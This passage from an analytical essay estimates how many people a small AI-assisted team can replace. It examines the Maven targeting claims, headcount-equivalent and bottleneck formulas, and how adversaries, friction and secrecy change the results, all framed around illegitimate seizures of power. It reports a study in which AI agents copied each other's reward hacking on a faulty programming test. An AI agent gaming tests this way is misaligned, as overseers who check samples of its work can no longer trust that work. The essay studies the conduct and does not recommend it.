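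Organizations assembled from strangers are the best choice for a main trial, because researchers can run several and assign people to them at random. Having one existing organization do the same job would then show how much the strangers' lack of shared routines mattered.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim that a small team with AI matched a large organization relies on an old record. The claim concerns the Maven Smart System, software the US military uses to choose targets, built largely by Palantir. The system puts data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map, uses AI to highlight possible targets, and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command.

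*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

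Probasco doesn't make clear what the corps matched, calling it "performance" in one place and "efficiency" in another, and gives no figure for either cell. The measure could be targets handled per day, minutes from detection to strike, or something else. The study drew on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, a visit to one exercise, and system data that the corps provided, but it cites no specific source for the match. Its purpose was to explain how the military and its contractors built Maven, and it left out operational details because the system was in use. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim, though it may well be true.

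Others have repeated Probasco's comparison with more confidence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* says that 20 soldiers managed "the same workload" as the 2003 staff, which Probasco never claimed.

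The corps achieved its result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open, and passing the target to a Marine missile unit took 743 minutes. A general told Army Times that this step now takes less than a minute. That is a big improvement, but the comparison is between Maven and an earlier version of itself, on one step. The corps had also rehearsed at least ten times by then, while the 2003 cell was working in a real war.

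The 2003 cell may not have had 2,000 people of its own, either. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, the cell worked with other planners in the air operations center before any attack went ahead. If the 2,000 were the staff of the whole center, most of their work had little to do with fleeting targets. Air Force Magazine (2003) counted about 20,000 strikes in that war, but only 156 "time-sensitive" targets and 686 "dynamic" ones, together equal to about 4 percent of the strikes. If the 2,000 had spread their time evenly over all strikes, these targets would have occupied about 84 people. Fleeting targets probably took more work than most, so 84 is likely too low, but the true number could still be far below 2,000.

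### What AI contributed

Twenty years of other technology separate the two cells. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before such systems people spent 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analyzing it. Taken literally, those figures mean that software that put all the data in one place could reduce the work of 2,000 analysts to that of 60, without using AI to recognize tanks. Cukor's figures come from an interview remark, not a measurement, but they suggest that much of the saving could have come from ordinary software.

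The claim is also weak evidence about language models. Defense One (2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude as an optional add-on to Maven, since the components that combine data and assess damage predate large language models. In November 2024, three months after the CSET study came out, Palantir announced the partnership that brought Claude to classified networks.

Other insiders give very different figures. Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps, said a classified study had found that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. That figure doesn't contradict the hundredth for catching fleeting targets, because planning a war is a different job. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a bolder comparison in an interview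 excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that in 2003, 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about a thousand targets, and that in 2026 one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks.

Six months is about 26 weeks, so the 2003 planners Sankar described needed 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks for a thousand targets. The person in 2026 needed one person-week. That would be a gain of 1,300 to 2,600 times, whereas the classified study that O'Callaghan described implies a gain of about ten times. Sankar's account of 2003 is a poor baseline because it is an executive's rough recollection of another organization's staffing, given while promoting a product.

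The 2026 war against Iran tested Maven on a far larger scale than any exercise. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. The Pentagon's chief AI officer puts the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A review in The Spectator argues that the fast initial pace owed more to advance planning than to AI, and that the later pace was roughly the same as in Iraq in 2003.

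None of these accounts gives the number of people who selected and checked the targets, so we know the output of the war's targeting work but not the size of its staff. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. At the conference Harper covered, a Pentagon official said the number of people using the system rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Many of them presumably do work other than targeting, and the total doesn't show how many the military could do without.

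### Speed and accuracy

A cell can also shrink by skipping work. In 2003 the targeting team had to estimate the risk to civilians before each strike and look for ways to reduce it, such as using a different weapon (Stutz, 2003, *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*). By the time of the Iran war, the civilian-harm team at the US command running the campaign had a third of its earlier staff, The Economist reports. On the war's first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 175 people, most of them children. The school's site had once belonged to a nearby naval base, and planners may have failed to recheck an old entry in the target list. If researchers counted only strikes, they would credit AI with staff reductions that came from dropping such checks.

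Army leaders hope Maven will eventually help a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If all 20 members of a cell did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Whether that is enough depends on how often they catch the system's mistakes, which the published comparison with 2003 doesn't cover.

Maven's early use in Somalia gives no reason to assume that accuracy improved along with speed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, found no evidence that AI reduced harm there. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). That is an increase from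 0.39 to 0.52 deaths per strike.

These figures don't show that AI caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The military also rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. The comparison with the 2003 cell has the same weakness, because more than the tools changed.

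### Whose labor counts

The Maven claim compares the members of one cell with everyone who supported another cell. A fairer comparison would count every hour anyone on either side spends on the job, whoever employs them.

Under this rule, a contractor who sits beside the soldiers and fixes the software during the exercise counts in full. Lawyers, commanders and analysts elsewhere in the institution count only for the hours they spend on these targets. Preparation counts in proportion to its use, so if engineers adapt the software for 50 cells, each cell's count includes a fiftieth of their work. Products that anyone can buy, such as standard satellite images or a general-purpose AI model, count as money, not people, just as nobody would add the employees who made the 2003 staff's computers and telephones to the 2,000.

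A data supplier that sells the same images to every customer provides a product, so its employees don't count unless they label images specially for the cell. Likewise, a model developer's engineers count if they retrain a model for this job.

Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies worked on Maven, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. Palantir field engineers worked alongside the corps in exercises and on deployments abroad. Researchers couldn't estimate this labor from contract payments alone, because some companies worked at a loss or started before they had a contract.

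The table shows how much the rule matters. It assumes that 10 engineers and 30 other staff helped the cell of 20 during the exercise, and that each of the 21 companies had 10 developers working full time. Those figures are invented. The 84 comes from the rough calculation above.

| Who counts | With Maven | In 2003 | 2003 staff per person with Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Maven cell alone, but all 2003 support staff | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
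| Everyone who helped during the work | 60 | 2,000 | 33 |
| Also a fiftieth of the developers' work | 64 | 2,000 | 31 |
| Also all of the developers' work | 270 | 2,000 | 7 |
| Everyone who helped, with the 2003 staff's other jobs removed | 60 | 84 | 1.4 |

Counting preparation on the 2003 side brings the ratio back up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* describes how American forces spent months before that war compiling dossiers on Iraqi targets and tactics. If that work was equivalent to another 500 people, the ratio in the second row would rise from 33 to 42.

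How much of the developers' work to count depends on who would use the system. A head of state who already controls it needs hardly any extra labor from its developers, but a group that had to build its own would need all 210, and any of them could refuse or tell others.

Headcount also misses suppliers that put no hours into the work but can stop it. Google left Project Maven in 2018, after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and Palantir took over. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then moved to replace Claude, but a senior official admitted that connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work, according to CSIS. Researchers should therefore list the suppliers a team depends on, and how long it would take to replace each one, next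 to the headcount. Adding the suppliers' thousands of employees to the headcount would hide that a team may need approval from only one of them.

### Giving both sides a fair chance

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers who compare an AI model with people report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. Developers who make no such comparison should explain why and describe how they obtained any expert judgments they used instead. The published Maven claim gives two round numbers for staff and almost none of the other information.

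Recruitment matters because a brilliant team can make its tools look better than they are. The 18th Airborne Corps is a specialized rapid-response force, and colleagues described O'Callaghan as one of the country's best artillerymen. The 2003 cell also had an outstanding reputation, so it's hard to tell which side had the better people. In a trial, researchers should recruit everyone from one pool of experienced workers and randomly assign them to teams and organizations. They should choose the heads of the organizations from people who have managed large staffs, because a hundred good planners under a novice manager would be an unfairly weak comparison.

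Pay can distort how hard each side works. If researchers offer every group a $10,000 prize for a good result, each member of a five-person team can win $2,000, but each member of a hundred-person organization can win only $100. The organization's members would have less reason to work hard, which would make AI look better than it is. A bonus of $2,000 per person would be fairer, but it would cost $200,000 for each organization that earns it. A smaller bonus, such as $200 per person in both groups, would cost less. Existing employees may work unusually hard if they think they could lose their jobs because of the result, so their employer should promise beforehand not to use the scores in staffing decisions.

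Both sides also need the same deadline and the same amount of practice. Researchers should log the hours people work, because a headcount would miss the extra labor if a team of five stays until midnight while the organization's staff go home at 5 p.m.

The Army could apply these standards to Maven in its regular exercises. Some 20-person cells would use the full system, others would use the same map and data with the AI switched off, and a larger staff would use separate, older tools. All would face the same practice targets, mixed with decoys and mock schools, and graders would record both speed and wrong approvals. If the cells without AI performed nearly as well as those with it, most of the reduction in staff would come from the shared map and data.

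## How can the result be expressed as a number of people?

The trials described so far produce scores, but a score of 70 doesn't show how many people a team has replaced. Researchers can convert scores into a number of people in two ways. They can find how many people without AI it takes to match a small team with AI, or how few people with AI could still do the job of a large organization.

### The headcount equivalent

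Let Q₀(n) be the average output of n people without AI, and Q₁(k) the average output of k people with AI. Everyone does the same job by the same deadline, and only work of a stated quality counts. The headcount equivalent of the AI-assisted team is

E(k) = the smallest n for which Q₀(n) ≥ Q₁(k).

The substitution ratio is E(k)/k, so if it takes 100 people to match five operators using AI, the ratio is 20. The published claim that Maven let 20 people do the work of 2,000 gives a ratio of 100.

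The deadline is part of the definition because changing it alone can change the headcount equivalent. In the earlier example, an agency needs about 104 readers to get through 50,000 public comments in a week. If one operator with AI also finishes in a week, the headcount equivalent is about 104. With a four-week deadline, it is about 26, even though the operator and the AI work as before.

The answer also depends on how quickly output grows as an unaided group gets larger. Suppose n people without AI produce n^b units of work, where b is below 1 if each extra person adds less than the one before. Five people with AI produce 25 units, so E is 25^(1/b).

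| b | Output of 5 people without AI | Headcount equivalent of the team with AI | Substitution ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6 | about 214 | 43 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | about 99 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | about 56 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 | 5 |

The team with AI produces 25 units in every row, but it matches four times as many people in the first row as in the third because large human groups are less efficient in the first. In this model, the substitution ratio equals U^(1/b), where U is the uplift ratio, the team's output with AI divided by its output without it. If AI doubles a team's output, the team matches a group 2.4 times its size when b is 0.8 and 3.2 times its size when b is 0.6.

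### Measuring how output grows with size

Researchers can't look b up, because estimates differ widely even for software projects, which leave unusually complete records. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) reports that output per person in open-source projects fell in proportion to n^−0.24 when measured in commits (saved changes to the code) and to n^−0.36 when measured in contributions. Total output then grows as n^0.76 or n^0.64, so producing the 25 units would take 69 people based on commits or 153 based on contributions.

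Two research groups at ETH Zürich disagreed about whether b is above or below 1. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) applied both groups' methods to the same 58 projects. Output grew more slowly than team size in all 58 by the first method, but faster in 55 of them by the second. The first method probably counted code that developers had written before they put a project online, which made tiny early teams look extremely productive. The second discarded estimates that weren't statistically significant, which removed many of the low ones. If b were 1.1, 19 people could produce the 25 units.

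Another problem with records of existing teams is that managers don't choose team sizes at random. In a study of nuclear power plants, *The Influence of Individual and Team Cognitive Ability*, operators in larger teams performed worse, possibly because leaders of struggling teams ask for more staff. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to groups of different sizes.

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) compared 47 teams of between 1 and 32 people. Each team had an hour to read 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines and map the damage they reported. This task is close to the work of an analysis cell. The score combined the share of reported events that were real with the share of real events that the team reported. Larger teams scored higher, but each extra person seemed to add less, and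 members of the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort than people working alone.

Mao and colleagues also pooled the reports of people who had worked alone. The pooled scores peaked at about eight person-hours and then fell, because the extra reports added errors and duplicates. Real teams of 16 or more, whose members could talk to each other, averaged 0.535, while pools of 16 or more people averaged 0.348. A team with AI that scored 0.45 would therefore look weaker than a real team of that size but stronger than a pool.

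The largest teams did about as well in one hour as the volunteers who mapped the real typhoon did in twelve hours. If 18 to 32 volunteers worked throughout, they put in 216 to 384 person-hours, compared with at most 32 for an experimental team. Neither group had AI, so the difference had other causes. If the experimental teams had used AI, someone comparing the two groups might have wrongly credited it with saving at least 85 percent of the labor.

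A headcount trial therefore needs unaided groups of several sizes, working under the same conditions as the team with AI. Suppose groups of 40 produce 18 units, groups of 80 produce 27, and the team with AI produces 25. Linear interpolation gives a headcount equivalent of about 71, and assuming a constant b between the two sizes gives about 70. The estimates are close because the team's output falls between those of the two measured group sizes. If the researchers had measured only groups of 5 and 10, they would have had to guess how much groups several times larger produce.

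### When no unaided group matches the team

Output may level off as more people are added, perhaps because the job can't be divided further. Suppose n people without AI produce 30n/(n + 20) units, which approaches 30 but never reaches it. It takes 100 of them to match a team with AI that produces 25 units, 180 to match one that produces 27, and 580 to match one that produces 29. No number of them can match a team that produces 31. Raising the AI team's output by 16 percent, from 25 to 29 units, makes its headcount equivalent nearly six times as large, so a small error in scoring output could change the result just as much.

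*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) defines a similar quantity, the "AI-equivalent sample size", for people looking for a good match. It is the smallest number of people someone has to meet in person to do better than on an AI platform, and it is infinite if no number is enough. That works in a mathematical model, where the result for every number of people is known. In an experiment, researchers have to distinguish between not having tested a large enough group and having found that larger groups don't help.

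If the team with AI outproduced the largest group tested, say 160 people, and output was still rising at that size, the result is "more than 160". If groups of 40, 80 and 160 all produced about 30 units and the team with AI produced 35, the researchers should report that unaided output leveled off at about 30, and give no headcount. Calling the result infinite would suggest that AI had replaced an endless number of workers, when adding workers beyond 40 just didn't increase output.

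The scoring can also limit how much output is measured. Mao and colleagues verified 49 events that their own teams had found and used them as the answer key, so no team could score higher than the key. If a new team with AI found a fiftieth event, researchers who reused the key would count it as a mistake. They should check such finds and add the real ones to the key before scoring anyone.

The uplift ratio can also be infinite, but for a different reason. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as infinite when people can't do a task at all without AI, and take that as a sign of a new and dangerous capability. Without AI, five people might score zero on a job that forty can do easily. The uplift ratio is then infinite, while the headcount equivalent is at most forty. For a study of power grabs, forty is the more useful figure, because it shows that anyone who could recruit forty people already had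 the capability.

### The fewest people who can still do the job

The second conversion starts with an organization of N people. Suppose AI takes over a share a of their work, and one person can supervise as much AI work as v people used to do. The organization then needs

N(1 − a) + Na/v

people. The first term is the work AI can't do, and the second is supervision. With N = 2,000, a = 0.95 and v = 100, that makes 100 + 19 = 119 people.

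Better supervision hardly reduces this number. If each person could supervise the work of 1,000 instead of 100, the organization would still need 102 people. If each person still supervised the work of 100 but AI took over 99 percent of the work instead of 95, it would need only 40. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) gives the maximum speedup as 1/(1 − f + f/S) when a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster. However large S is, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − f), so if AI can do 95 percent of the work, the organization can shrink by at most a factor of 20.

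The share a is hard to measure, even for companies that track their own use of AI closely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. In August, however, AI completed only 26 percent of the company's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision. With N = 2,000 and v = 100, the first figure would imply 416 people and the second 1,485. The second is the better guide to staffing because writing code is only part of the job, but it may overstate the number of people needed because AI also speeds up work that people supervise closely.

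An average value of a can hide where the remaining people are. Suppose the 2,000 people work for an inspection agency with three departments, and v is 100 in each (the figures are invented):

| Department | Staff before | Share AI takes over | Staff still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 1,500 | 99% | 30 |
| Analysis | 400 | 95% | 24 |
| Field inspections | 100 | 35% | 65 |
| Whole agency | 2,000 | 95% | 119 |

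Inspectors were 5 percent of the staff and are now more than half. Field inspections have become the bottleneck, the work that limits how far the organization can shrink. Perfect AI for paperwork would reduce the staff by at most 15 more people, because the other 15 people left on paperwork are supervisors. Robots that could do every inspection would reduce it by 64.

The formula is optimistic in that it adds up the small remainders of many jobs as if anyone could do them. If the remaining 5 percent of each analyst's job is a different specialty, 20 people may not know enough to do it all. The formula could also be too pessimistic, since 119 people need less coordination than 2,000.

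These two conversions should roughly agree when they describe the same job. If it takes at least 119 people with AI to do the work of 2,000 without it, the headcount equivalent of 119 is about 2,000 and the substitution ratio is about 17. But researchers can't apply a ratio of 20 measured on a team of five to a team of a hundred. In the example with b = 0.7, doubling the team with AI from five to ten might multiply its output by only 1.4, because the operators get in each other's way. The ten would then match about 161 people without AI, and the ratio would fall to 16.

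### Hours, revenue, cost and task length

Hours saved are easier to measure than people replaced. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, estimates the hours saved when an expert reviews a model's output, tries again if it isn't good enough, and does the task alone if the model still fails. For example, if a task takes an hour, reviewing takes ten minutes and 70 percent of outputs are usable, an expert who tries the model once needs 28 minutes on average (10 + 0.3 × 60). *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) counts the time saved on failed outputs as zero, which would overstate the savings in this example because the expert loses ten minutes on each failure.

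The hours AI saves can be added up into full-time jobs, but an organization may not be able to do without that many people. If AI saves each of 200 employees one day a week, the total is equivalent to 40 full-time jobs. An office of 200 people who can take over each other's tasks might manage with 160, but if each of them runs a separate village post office, none can leave. The research organization Epoch AI asked about replacement more directly in a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, described in its *Economic impact of AI*. One in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. That is evidence of substitution, but it doesn't show how much work each of them stopped handing over.

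Revenue per employee is a popular figure for small companies that use AI, but it is a poor measure of labor. A company with 100 employees and $20 million in revenue can double the figure by moving 50 employees to a contractor, though the same number of people still do the work. Revenue also rises when a company raises its prices or has few competitors. A secret police force or a relief agency may have no revenue.

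AI can cost far less than people even when the two do about equally well. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance exam. One AI tutor produced gains equivalent to those from human tutoring, within a margin of about 4 percentage points. It cost about 7 cents a session, compared with $75 for human tutoring, and each point gained cost 918 times as much with a human. The number of tutors one operator could replace would depend on how many sessions that person can organize and check, not on this cost ratio. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that AI prices were falling 13-fold a year. At that rate the cost ratio would pass 10,000 within a year, even if the number of students an operator could handle stayed the same.

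*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the volume of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them. By the same reasoning, reading 50,000 public comments is a five-minute task done 50,000 times, so a model with a very short horizon could replace the hundred people reading them. But a model with a much longer horizon might not replace anyone in an office whose work is persuading other people.

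Estimates from METR's measure also become less reliable near the limit of the test. By May 2026, METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one error in the analysis lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on older ones. A headcount equivalent taken from the flat part of a curve would be just as sensitive to such corrections.

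### Why counting copies doesn't give a headcount

Forethought's figure of 5 to 50 billion AI workers by 2030 is one of several attempts to convert computing power into workers, and the results depend on the method more than on almost anything else. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that GPT-5 generated each day. Dividing this by the tokens a person might "think" in a working day gives 80 million workers, while dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI settles on 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, and this estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. Comparing the same hardware with the computing power of human brains gives 100,000.

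Chan and colleagues use a similar token calculation to estimate that one company could run the equivalent of 2 to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models. They add that so many researchers might not be useful, because the researchers could duplicate each other's work, lack computing power for experiments, or have to wait for tasks that AI can't do or that take a long time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide the work among millions of AI researchers and combine the results.

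Multiplying the number of copies by their speed hides this problem. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Multiplying these gives about 50 million. Suppose a job has ten steps that must happen in order, each taking a person eight hours. Fifty million copies working at human speed would need 80 hours, while one copy working 50 times as fast would need 1.6. If one of the steps is waiting for a ship to arrive, neither can shorten it.

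In the inspection agency, AI does the work of 1,900 people. Once there are enough copies to do that work, the agency still employs 119 people, however many more copies are added. Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise finds that the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The staffing formula assumes the strongest possible bottlenecks, because extra paperwork cannot make up for a missing inspector.

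Somebody also has to direct the copies. If three people ran 5 billion AI workers, each would be responsible for about 1.7 billion, compared with 100 in the example. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, and such systems might supervise each other well enough to make this possible. The number of copies would then be a better guide, at least for work that AI can divide up. For current systems, it mainly shows whether a shortage of computing power would limit a small group.

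### What to report

Researchers should give the headcount equivalent as a range, because two modest uncertainties can produce a very large one. In the example with b = 0.7, if the team's output could be anywhere from 22 to 28 units, the headcount equivalent runs from 83 to 117. If b could also be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, it runs from 48 to 258. The lower end matters most for claims that AI has replaced many people, and the upper end for claims that AI is safe.

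Researchers can calculate the range by drawing groups at random from the trial's own data, allowing repeats, and recalculating the headcount equivalent several thousand times. In some of these draws, no unaided group will match the team. If that happens in 8 percent of them, a 95 percent interval has no upper limit, because it leaves out only the top 2.5 percent. The researchers should then report only the lower limit, such as "at least 48". They shouldn't drop the draws without a match, because that would make the team look less capable than it may be.

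The number should also be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. A complete result might be that five operators, working 50 hours each and using $4,000 of computing, matched 70 unaided people on relief plans that scored at least 75 and were ready within ten days. The result should also include how far short an unaided group can fall and still count as a match. With b = 0.7 and an output of 25 units, accepting unaided groups that fall two units short lowers the headcount equivalent from 99 to 88.

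Finally, researchers should measure each kind of work separately and identify the kind where AI replaces the fewest people. Five operators might match 120 people at planning routes but only six at phoning depots and finding out who is lying about their stocks. If someone has to phone forty depots every morning, the operators will have to recruit more people to make the calls, however good the AI is at planning.

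## Would the result hold under opposition, secrecy and friction?

Five operators who match a hundred people on the relief job do so under easy conditions. Nobody tries to stop them, they can ask anyone anything, and their software works. People who take or hold power illegitimately face opposition. They also need secrecy, which limits what they can ask or reveal, and they run into friction, the build-up of small failures. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who introduced the term in *On War* (1832), illustrates it with a traveler who expects to cover two more stages of his journey before dark. The next station has no fresh horses, the road gets worse, and he ends up glad to find any bed at all.

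These conditions would lower almost any group's output, but they change the headcount equivalent only if the team with AI and the unaided organizations lose different shares of theirs. In the earlier example, n people without AI produced n^0.7 units, and five operators with AI produced 25, which matched about 99 people. If a condition leaves the team with a share r₁ of its output and unaided groups of every size with a share r₀, the headcount equivalent becomes

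99 × (r₁/r₀)^(1/0.7).

If the team loses 20 percent and the organizations lose 10 percent, the result is 84 people, but if the organizations lose 30 percent, it is 120. Evidence that AI does worse in difficult settings therefore doesn't by itself show that it replaces fewer people there.

### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a closed bridge, an opponent can learn how the planners respond and exploit it. If the relief planners always send extra trucks to the town that reports the worst shortage, a rival can divert the trucks with false reports. Software that always responds the same way is especially easy to exploit like this. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared human and automated defenders of a practice computer network. The automated defenders always took the same action for the same input, and the human operators were the best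 at avoiding false alerts. Language models are less predictable, but an opponent with access to the same model can still study how it usually responds.

AI can also help a small team respond to an opponent, for example by replanning every route overnight while a large organization's staff are asleep. This advantage shrinks if the opponent has AI too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI attacker reached 41 to 100 percent of its targets on undefended practice networks, but only 0 to 55 percent once AI defenders were at work. Most of the researchers work for security companies, one of which supplied some of the networks, so they have an interest in showing that defended networks make better tests. Still, the gap is so large that a score from an undefended network is a poor guide to performance on a defended one. A small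 model also defended some networks as well as a leading one did, so an opponent may not need AI as good as the team's.

Opponents can also take away things that AI can't easily replace. Suppose a social media platform bans the flood campaign's accounts on the sixth day, as platforms do with influence operations they detect. AI could rewrite every post within minutes, but the campaign would have lost its audience. A large staff could still reach some residents by phone or at their doors.

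### Dependence on an AI provider

A company that supplies AI can refuse requests, log them or close a team's account. An organization can lose employees too, but it seldom loses nearly all of its labor at once. In the example, five people without AI produce only 3.1 units instead of 25. If they lose access for two days out of ten, they produce about 20.6 units, and their headcount equivalent falls from 99 to 75. These figures apply only if the lost days are like any others. If the outage comes on the only day when the convoy can leave, the team may fail completely.

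A team that loses its provider could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that such models lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in internal tests in 2025. Newer AISI results, reported in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, put the lag at about four months on narrow hacking tasks and seven on simulated networks. If other kinds of work show similar lags, a prepared team that lost its provider would still have AI, but it would be some months behind the best. The team would still need hardware and someone who could run the model, and an unprepared team might spend those two days setting it up.

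### Small failures

Several tests from 2026 ran AI agents on the same tasks in clean and messy settings. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 382 professional tasks, such as dispatching trains and processing permits, in environments that another language model simulated. The models completed an average of 67.5 percent of the tasks when everything worked, 62.6 percent when tools sometimes returned visible errors such as timeouts, and 53.4 percent when tools silently returned incomplete or outdated data. Repeating the request would have fixed either kind of fault, but the model first had to notice the silent ones by spotting problems in the data.

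Losses were of a similar size in other benchmarks. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) reports an average drop in accuracy of 20.8 percent. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), where agents operate ordinary computer interfaces, the best agent's score fell from 85.6 to 71.4 percent. Two agents that both scored 40 percent without interference performed very differently with it. Two AI systems may therefore score the same in a trial without interference even when one is much more fragile.

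The software around a model also affects how well it handles cluttered workspaces. *DuMateBench* (2026) tested five agent systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8, and added old backups, duplicates and conflicting files to their workspaces. Four of the systems' scores fell by 9 to 20 percentage points. The fifth system, which shares the benchmark's name, lost fewer than 2 points, perhaps because its developers designed it for similar workspaces.

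Practice can make agents worse at handling noise. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), agents that had learned skills under clean conditions improved from about 80 to 90 points on clean tests. On two kinds of noisy tests, they scored about 4 and 6 points below agents that had learned nothing. Agents that learned in the same noise as the test scored lower still. Operators who spend a month refining their system on clean data might similarly do worse in a real crisis than beginners would.

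None of these tests measured how much a large human organization loses under the same conditions. It could lose more than the AI team, since its work passes between more people. If each handover succeeds 98 percent of the time, a job with ten handovers avoids mistakes 82 percent of the time, and a job with two avoids them 96 percent of the time. The AI team has this advantage only if its agents don't create as many handovers among themselves.

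### Shared errors and spare capacity

People in a large organization make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same one. Suppose a clerk has a 2 percent chance of misreading a new customs rule. If a hundred clerks read it independently, about two get it wrong, and their colleagues may notice. If a hundred copies of a model have the same error rate but always read the rule the same way, there is a 98 percent chance that all are right and a 2 percent chance that all are wrong, which would send every convoy to the border with the wrong papers. The average number of errors is two in both cases, but the clerks are very unlikely to all be wrong at once.

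Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, tested in a team setting, never copied a cheat, so the choice of model matters. These were deliberate violations on one type of task, and no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem. But an operator who checks a sample of the agents' work could miss a shortcut that spreads to a third of them within hours of the check.

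Large staffs also have spare capacity. If two people fall ill, a team of five loses 40 percent of its staff, while an organization of a hundred loses 2 percent. Staff who seem unnecessary on a normal day may be able to cover for such losses. Public Safety Canada summarizes research on a network of cannabis growers in which every strategy for disrupting the network failed, and some made it more efficient. The network had probably been running inefficiently, and the disruption forced it to reorganize. A small team using AI has a different kind of reserve because it can start more copies of the AI within minutes, but those copies can't drive to a depot to check its contents.

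### How many people can keep a secret?

Secrecy is the condition most likely to favor small teams, because each person who knows a secret can give it away. The earlier calculation with a 1 percent chance of informing left out time. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, includes it by assuming that each of N people has the same small probability p of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of exposure, so the chance of exposure within t years is

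L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

This version holds only if N stays constant. The original paper also applied it to groups whose members die or leave, and found that their chance of having been exposed eventually fell. That is impossible, and nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared it to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the changing rate over time instead:

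L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds).

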